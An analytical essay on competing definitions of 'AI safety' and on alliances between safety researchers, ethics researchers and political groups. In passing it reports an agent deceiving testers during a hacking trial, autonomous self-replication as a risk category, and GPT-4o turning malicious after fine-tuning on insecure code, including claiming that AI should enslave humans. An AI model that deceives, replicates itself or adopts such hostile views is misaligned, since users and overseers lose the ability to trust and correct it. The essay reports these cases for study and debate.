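Singhal compares a trained model to a speed bump, an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour. A speed bump keeps enforcing an engineer's instruction to slow down after the engineer has left, and a trained model similarly carries out the judgments of people who are no longer present. Even the word "rogue" depends on what someone decided to prohibit, since another company's policy might permit the same behaviour.

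Singhal finds the same omission in the rules. OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication covers a model that copies itself on someone's orders, but leaves out the person who gave them. SB 53 treats some kinds of deception by a model as a critical safety incident. It exempts tests designed to provoke deception, but otherwise does not mention whoever prompted or deployed the model. Singhal wants incident reports to record who made the decisions as well as what the model did.

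That is a sensible reform, and people can still describe models as agents under it. The British institute's report on its runaway hacking test described both the agent's deception and its staff's mistake in configuring a prompt. Chan and colleagues' comparison with negligent employers supports the same point, since a court can hold an employer responsible while recognizing that the employee also acted.

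One of Singhal's examples also shows why the model's behaviour deserves separate study. Researchers trained GPT-4o on a narrow set of insecure code examples. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and asserted that AI should enslave humans. Singhal takes this as a reason to regulate training data. But nobody had put that opinion into the code, and nobody could have predicted it from a list of everyone who contributed to the model. Singhal accepts that training can produce behaviour that none of the contributors anticipated. Somebody has to study that behaviour, even if the model's makers remain responsible for the result.

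Singhal's other main complaint is that company frameworks provide security, not safety. They keep a model within a boundary the company chose, whereas safety means that society will tolerate the remaining risk from the whole system. The strongest counterargument, as Singhal acknowledges, is that the frameworks already consider how people will use a model and what harm remains. Singhal replies that the company still chooses the risks, sets the thresholds and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. This is a problem of who has authority, and it would remain even if the frameworks covered tools as thoroughly as agents.

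### The case for a narrow label

Even people who accept all these criticisms might want "AI safety" to have a narrow meaning. *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted one name for keeping AI from killing everyone and another for making banks' AI "make fair loans". He thought it wiser to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre, who had urged safety-minded people to take up autonomous weapons, also preferred precise terms, and said that someone worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

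Albergotti, the technology editor of Semafor, compared the field to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American agency that protects workers from physical harm. That agency would struggle if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and reduce carbon emissions. Focus can also protect work that few people are pressing for. Applicants rejected by a bank can complain to a regulator or sue, but superintelligence has no victims yet who could do the same. In an agency that dealt with every harm from AI, the staff who worried about superintelligence would compete for money with colleagues who had complaints to answer every day.

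Another argument was political. In March 2024, a White House advisory committee on AI discussed what the term should cover. An attendee told Semafor there was concern that it would combine political subjects, such as content moderation, with less political ones, such as preventing bioweapons, and that conservatives might then dismiss all of it as "woke AI". Google's Gemini had recently depicted America's founding fathers as Black, and advocates feared that such incidents would damage the whole safety movement. Yudkowsky suspected that some people who worked on bias were trying to broaden the term to stop efforts to prevent human extinction, though Semafor reported no evidence for this.

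Later events partly support the political argument. When the British government dropped bias from its institute's work in 2025, it kept weapons and cyberattacks. But defining safety narrowly offers little protection from politicians who dislike limits on AI. Khlaaf and Myers West quote American Vice-President JD Vance dismissing "hand-wringing about safety" in general. A year later, Hegseth attacked Anthropic over weapons and surveillance rather than the ethnicity of people in generated pictures.

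Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Semafor that the foundational research on AI safety had always used a broad definition and that the British institute had tried to narrow it. American policy in 2023 also included the mental health of young people, fraud against the elderly and surveillance of workers, which all had some support in both parties. The 2015 research priorities support Nelson's account, since they covered privacy and jobs, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published a year later, limited its agenda to accidents.

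*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) gives a longer history in which both camps are newcomers. "Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for how words for harm come to cover more. Researchers on bullying, for example, once studied repeated, deliberate aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. They later included shunning among adult colleagues, as well as single or unintentional acts.

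Fearnley and Habli start from a common engineering definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment. They argue that in AI the word has expanded to cover milder harms, such as low mood, and new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and human extinction. A researcher who focuses on extinction and calls bias an intrusion into AI safety is therefore defending one recent addition to the term against another.

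Fearnley and Habli don't say whether expanding what counts as AI safety is good overall. The expansion encourages developers to state which harms they have considered and why. But it has also caused quarrels within the field, and blurred terms make it easier for companies to present ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety. Fearnley and Habli think some distinctions are worth keeping because they help people assign responsibility and choose suitable methods.

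*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) makes a related proposal, which bases the scope of AI safety on what engineers can assess. It would add psychological harm to the traditional list of harms but leave out systemic harm, on the grounds that current safety methods can't handle it. A chatbot or a feed that worsened a teenager's depression would count, but a feed that slowly changed a country's politics probably would not. The proposal leaves out something important, but it has the advantage of treating chatbots and feeds alike.

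None of these arguments for a narrower meaning of "AI safety" depends on agency. Yudkowsky cared about extinction, Albergotti about workload and politics, and Fearnley and colleagues about method. Someone could accept any of these arguments and still count a catastrophe that people caused with a tool as an AI safety problem.

### Would counting every harm change anyone's work?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose the broadest definition, under which AI safety includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI systems. They judge a definition by whether it explains what existing safety research has in common and whether using it would help to reduce harm.

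Their proposal does well by the first standard. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because the text it learned from contained both. A field that covered only the bomb instructions would split one technical problem in two. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also point out that two papers can report similar experiments on today's models while only one presents its results as relevant to future catastrophes. A field defined by catastrophe would include only that paper, although both contribute equally to research.

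Their definition would still exclude research on whether a company's power over people is legitimate, or on using AI to invent new kinds of political representation, unless the research aimed to reduce harm. The definition also depends on what counts as AI. The fund's program in the Flash Crash followed a fixed rule, so people who had argued about whether it was an agent might instead start arguing about whether it was AI.

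The second standard is harder to meet. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first chooses projects by how much harm they are expected to prevent, the second automatically favours future catastrophes, and the third accepts only engineering methods. The first does best, but this is close to true by definition. Adopting a broader idea of the field doesn't make a real funder good at estimating expected harm. The funder might favour projects with visible victims and quick results, which is Christiano's problem with easily measured goals applied to research itself.

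Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects. An audit of the bank's model would prevent 200 wrongful refusals. A study of deceptive models might slightly reduce the chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people on Earth. A reduction of one in a billion would save 8 lives on average, and a reduction of one in a trillion would save 0.008. The funder can't determine by experiment which estimate is closer. Both projects count as AI safety under the proposal, so it doesn't help the funder choose between them. Bogosian and Aguirre had the same difficulty with autonomous weapons.

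Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate a version of this objection, that a broad field would give less priority to catastrophes. They answer that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it were the best way to reduce harm, though they suspect it isn't.

Their proposal would have more effect on who gets considered for grants and expert advice. They want researchers on social and catastrophic harms to publish in the same places, companies to stop separating "ethics" teams from "safety" teams, and funders to accept applications that never mention catastrophe. The auditor of the loan model could then apply for a safety grant, and a legislator who asked for an expert on AI safety might hear from someone who studies discrimination. But a researcher already convinced that extinction matters most would probably continue the same work.

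A funder could adopt the broad definition and still reserve part of its budget for research on systems that might resist correction, because that research needs special methods and attracts few other supporters. Studies of deceptive models would then not have to compete with the loan audit for money every year, and the auditor could seek funding without arguing that unfair lending could lead to human extinction.

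## What did the boundary cost the field in allies?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini proposed that researchers on social harms and researchers on catastrophes share journals and conferences. Doing so might also lead the two groups to help each other when they ask governments to regulate AI companies. But the field lost an ally through its narrow idea of AI safety only if someone who would otherwise have helped stayed away because of it. It is harder to show that this happened than to show that the two groups are far apart.

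### Who writes papers with whom?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used co-authorship to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics. They began with 102,329 papers that 12 conferences on AI and language processing had published since 2020. They kept papers that contained any of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard those that weren't mainly about either subject, which left 6,442. A paper with only safety keywords counted as safety, one with only ethics keywords as ethics, and one with both as mixed. They classified authors the same way, by adding up the keywords in their papers.

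Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people from the same community. If people in the two communities had picked co-authors at random, the figure would have been about half. Oddly, it was lower for each community separately, at 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. The reason is that a link between the communities counts against both of them but appears only once in the total. For every 100 such links, the percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics:

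- Safety: 277 / (277 + 100) = 73.5%
- Ethics: 214 / (214 + 100) = 68.2%
- Overall: (277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

This calculation allows for only two groups, yet Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of these authors as mixed. They apparently either left out the mixed authors or assigned each to one side. If they left them out, the 83.1% figure excludes the people most likely to work across the divide.

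Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors that connect safety researchers with ethics researchers. The best-connected 5% of authors accounted for 88.1% of these chains. (The abstract refers to 5% of papers, but they ranked authors.) They concluded that contact between the fields depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so it is high mostly because a few people in this network have a great many co-authors.

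A better sign of separation is that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But pairs of ethics researchers were slightly less likely to be that close, at 15.0%.

The study's safety keywords include "agentic AI", "tool AI" and "loss of control". Its ethics keywords include "attention economy", "political polarization" and "meaningful human control", a phrase common in debates about autonomous weapons. A paper about feeds that polarise voters would therefore tend to count as ethics, and a paper about agents as safety, whoever wrote it, so the study can't test whether agency created the divide. But a specialist from each field reviewed the lists, so at least a few researchers thought the boundary ran roughly where the hypothesis puts it.

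Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score how far 3,555 papers, about half from each field, engaged with the other field's concerns. They classed 95.4% as "disengagement", which they describe as a deliberate refusal to engage. That seems unfair to many of the papers, since someone who studies why image classifiers fail in fog has no particular reason to discuss racial bias in sentencing.

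Only 32 papers rejected the other field outright. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely to do so as safety papers, but only 1.48% of them did. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that safety papers tend to focus on agents acting autonomously, and ethics papers on people harmed when they interact with such systems. Of the papers that engaged with the other field, only six dealt with whether systems that are safe individually stay safe together. That was the problem in the Flash Crash, but it has not been a main subject of discussion between the two fields.

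### The letters of 2023

Hostility was easier to find in public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), the four responded by accusing the letter's writers of "fearmongering and AI hype".

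Mitchell said that ignoring "active harms right now" was a privilege some people didn't have, and that the letter's story about AI benefited the institute's supporters. According to Reuters, the institute got most of its money from Elon Musk's foundation, though its president, Max Tegmark, said Musk had no part in drafting the letter. In their joint reply, the four wrote that accountability "properly lies not with the artefacts but with their builders".

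That last objection is about agency. They thought that describing a machine as the source of danger let its makers off too lightly, much as Singhal later argued. So the field's way of talking about agents helped put off potential allies here, although the complaints about priorities and money would have remained without it. Listing more harms might not have won them over, since the letter had already warned that AI could flood the internet with propaganda.

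Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the letter also cited, was closer to its position. She agreed with parts of it but said AI didn't need to reach human-level intelligence to worsen risks such as nuclear war and climate change. She disagreed about how capable a system has to be, not about whether it acts alone. Tegmark replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing researchers didn't imply they endorsed the letter.

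The Future of Life Institute now counts 31,810 signatures on the letter. In May 2023 a much shorter statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The signatures gave the subject a respectability it had lacked. They probably also confirmed the suspicions of people who thought talk of extinction served the companies.

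The split was never complete. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth organisation that had started by opposing the use of algorithms to decide who stays in jail before trial. The institute's *FLI Open Letters* page describes it as a call for three American policies to address both current and future harms. Mitchell's 2025 paper against fully autonomous agents reached a conclusion that many safety researchers shared, though she didn't become a supporter of the institute.

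### Alliances over legislation

California's Senate Bill 1047 tested whether a bill about catastrophes could attract people with other concerns. It would have required the developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the bill with the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which counts discrimination as a safety problem. A model that satisfied one of these documents could still cause the harm the other was meant to prevent.

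Wang argued that this ambiguity has advantages. Sociologists call something a "boundary object" if different groups can cooperate around it without agreeing on exactly what it is. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used "safety" this way, to cover civil rights and workers' jobs as well as biological weapons. But Wang worried that talk of risks to all humanity made it easy to avoid asking whom a policy would make safe.

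The bill's sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risk; Encode Justice; and Economic Security Action California, which campaigns on economic inequality. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women also urged the governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

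Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it regulated models by size instead of by whether people used them for risky decisions, so it would miss smaller, specialised systems. The narrow definition may have helped lose his support, but the burden on the industry seems to have mattered more to him. A year later he signed SB 53, which was also limited to the largest general-purpose models and to catastrophes but imposed lighter duties on companies.

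In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws about AI. The ban threatened rules on deepfakes, scams and children's use of chatbots as well as any on catastrophic risk, so people who had never worked together had the same reason to object. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a weaker version, then turned against it because she thought it would leave children and musicians unprotected. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

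The opponents didn't need to agree on what AI safety meant, because they all stood to lose something. Such an alliance is harder to keep together when it has to propose a law than when it has to stop one. President Trump later tried to block state regulation by executive order.

### Bannon, Sanders and the teachers' union

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute proposed a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety described the supporters as a bipartisan coalition and counted more than 50,000 signatures. The signers included Hinton and Bengio, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both signed the 2023 statement, which called for making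 the risk of extinction a priority, but they did not sign the 2025 proposal, which would ban what their companies are trying to build.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a wider statement that followed in March 2026, warns of "a race to replace" people as creators, caregivers and companions, then in most jobs and decisions. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* lists supporters such as the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Stuart Russell and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, also signed. She had co-founded the AI Now Institute, whose researchers have been among the safety field's sharpest critics, so the old quarrel did not stop everyone on that side from signing.

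In September the Future of Life Institute brought many of these people together for a "Pro-Human Assembly". *Scoop*, an Axios article (Curi, 2026), listed speakers including Senator Bernie Sanders, Bannon, Blackburn, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic over safety fears. Their aims differed. Randi Weingarten, head of the teachers' federation, pointed to an agreement with Microsoft that protects students' data. Megan Garcia, who had sued Character.AI after her son's death, wanted Congress to protect children from both chatbots and social media, and refused to trade one law for the other. She connected social media with chatbots, which safety researchers mostly had not done.

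Humans First, another of the new groups, organises town hall meetings around the United States. Spitfire News reported on one in a Manhattan church, where more than fifty people talked about jobs, children's learning and surveillance. All three speakers had a background in left-wing organising. Joe Allen, another organiser who attended, was a Trump voter and former correspondent for Bannon's podcast. The group's director of conservative coalitions had co-founded Women for Trump.

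Some speakers told the audience that AI might become more intelligent than people and kill everyone. The Center for AI Safety had incubated the group, which has since become independent. So an AI safety organisation had deliberately helped start a movement with a much broader agenda.

The alliance has strains. Humans First supports a Florida bill that would require a parent's permission for children to have accounts with companion chatbots. Enforcing this would probably require websites to check everyone's age, perhaps by collecting identity documents. But nearly everyone at the Manhattan meeting raised a hand when asked whether they worried about mass surveillance. Spitfire News doubted that people on the left would have much say in how Republican officials applied such laws. Allen dismissed the objections to age checks.

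It's too early to tell how much these alliances can achieve. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had made AI safety central to his campaign for Congress, lost his primary in June. Curi thought it was far from settled whether such unusual alliances would change policy.

### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Many critics in the ethics field refused to support warnings about extinction because they thought such warnings drew attention away from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If attention worked this way, an alliance would be a mistake for anyone who cared about bias or jobs.

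Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. A control group read no headlines. Everyone else read five news headlines with short introductions, all on one subject: AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, and some also rated how likely each kind was and how much it would matter.

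The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms:

- In the first experiment, people who read them also thought AI more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points out of five.
- In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This is what the critics would predict, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of comparisons.
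- In the third and largest, with 4,800 people, the same rating was 0.11 points higher, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

People in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, and Hoes and Gilardi reasonably concluded that the headlines did not crowd out other worries. But people can worry about both kinds of harm more easily than funders can pay for work on both, since money spent on one can't be spent on the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, regulators' attention and the choice of experts. A reader's opinion after five headlines is also weak evidence of the effect of years of news coverage.

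The critics may therefore be right about institutions even if they are wrong about the public. The British AI institute's decision to drop bias as a topic partly fits their account. But the experiments weaken one reason for refusing to campaign together, because a speaker who mentions extinction at a town hall probably won't make the audience forget about jobs.

Polls suggest that safety campaigners' larger problem is getting people to care about extinction at all. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which American voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than the immigration enforcement agency ICE. They ranked job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance fairly high among their worries. In a 2025 poll by the organisation Seismic, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Women were more than twice as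 concerned about AI as men, yet few women work in AI safety.

Those rankings may have changed since the hacking incidents of 2026. Even in 2025, ranking existential risk last didn't mean that people rejected the idea. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments thought an existential catastrophe less likely than present harms but about as serious if it happened. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argued that talking directly about the most severe risks would not build the movement needed to make governments act. Its title suggests starting instead with harms people can already see.

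### Would a movement forget about extinction?

Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, argued in September 2025 that safety advocates would regret trying this. He thought they were about to "change the AI policy debate for the worse". His argument, as he also explained it to Transformer, goes roughly as follows:

1. A movement needs large numbers of people, and most of them care about jobs, children or the data centre next door.
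2. Politicians respond to what draws the crowds, so they offer a pause on building data centres or a law on child safety.
3. Once they have passed it, they feel they have dealt with AI, and the law contains nothing about catastrophic risk.
4. Meanwhile, the field has damaged its two main political assets, which are the credibility of its experts and the vague support of most people for regulating AI.

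Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points out that striking Hollywood writers, people protesting against a data centre and researchers who write about superintelligence have little in common. Rousing the public also risks violence. In April 2026 a man who had written about extinction from AI allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. PauseAI, a protest group whose online forum he had used, condemned the attack.

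Alex McCoy, who runs the left-wing side of Humans First, replied that Congress would legislate about AI with or without safety advocates, and that organised groups of voters would shape the result. He said that if the field stays out of politics, "its concerns will be left out". John Sherman, a former television producer who campaigns about the risk of extinction from AI, thought advocates had to take "side roads" through subjects like children and data centres. The Center for AI Safety had hired Sherman to reach the public, but parted ways with him about two weeks later, after clips emerged of him talking about burning down AI labs. He said he regretted the language. The episode supports Leicht's worry about credibility, since an AI safety organisation had chosen Sherman for the job.

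The evidence so far partly supports each side. The Florida bill that Humans First promoted was about children and chatbots, as Leicht would expect. But Bannon and Rice both signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, whose only demand was a ban until two conditions were met. People with very different priorities can evidently unite behind a demand about catastrophic risk, at least when all they have to do is sign a statement.

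SB 53 doesn't fit either account neatly. After vetoing the earlier bill, Newsom had asked academic experts for advice, which is the kind of influence Leicht favours. But Encode and Economic Security Action California also sponsored the new bill, so an alliance beyond the safety field helped to pass a law about catastrophes. The alliance was made up of organisations that could agree on the text of a bill, and was not a mass movement.

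Leicht's argument also doesn't cover the doubts that potential allies may have about why they are being recruited. Some safety advocates hope that people who come to a meeting about jobs will leave worried about superintelligence. Kate Gage, in *The AI Factions*, describes a group of "AI populists" who also use harms like job losses and deepfakes to recruit people, but for a campaign against the concentration of wealth and power. A worker at such a meeting might reasonably wonder whether anyone there cares about the job for its own sake. Safety researchers who had taken up the problems of weapons, trading or recommender systems mainly as practice for AGI had already given similar grounds for doubt.

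### Funding, friends and party politics

The field might have had few allies even without a narrow definition, because for years it didn't look for them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Funding for popular videos came later, and an episode of the YouTube show *SciShow* sponsored by the campaign group ControlAI drew 1.8 million views. Some advocates had avoided publicity because they feared it would start a race to build superintelligence. That fear was partly justified, since Bostrom's bestseller helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

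Money also kept the field close-knit. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.) Recipients of such grants often know one another socially, and many live in the San Francisco area or London. David Krueger, who had studied hidden incentives in recommenders, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at ordinary conferences. A common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

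Researchers who study how language models work internally split into two groups that kept apart, much as safety and ethics researchers did. Academics in language processing complained that newcomers from AI safety ignored their conferences and rediscovered their methods. Yet both groups study the same models, and neither needs to decide which harms count to do that work. This suggests that friendships, funding and places of publication could produce much of the separation that Roytburg and Miller measured, even without a disagreement about the scope of AI safety.

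Ties to AI companies have put off people who would accept almost any definition of safety. In a survey of 17 safety experts, Daniel Filan compared the situation to one in which people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. Humans First asks politicians to pledge to refuse money from a list of companies that includes Anthropic. Public First Action, a non-profit that also wants stronger oversight of AI, took $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The two groups support many of the same things, but a politician who accepted help from Public First Action might break the Humans First pledge.

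The field's association with effective altruism causes trouble with both parties. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as nearly as left-wing as Senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they "are the devil". From the right, Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* attacks Humans First as a fake grassroots movement created by effective altruists to infiltrate conservative politics. It calls safety "the most elastic word in Washington" and warns that the word can mean child protection one moment and the suppression of political speech the next. This partisan attack is not neutral evidence about the group, but it shows that a broader agenda can lose allies too, as some people had feared when the White House committee discussed the term in 2024.

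A narrow definition probably did the most damage to relations with the ethics field, whose members complained in 2023 that safety advocates were neglecting people already suffering. Most of that complaint was about priorities. Many of the critics would have welcomed a letter asking companies to fix biased recommender systems before worrying about extinction, whether it called the systems tools or agents. Only the argument about builders and artefacts objected directly to treating AI as an agent.
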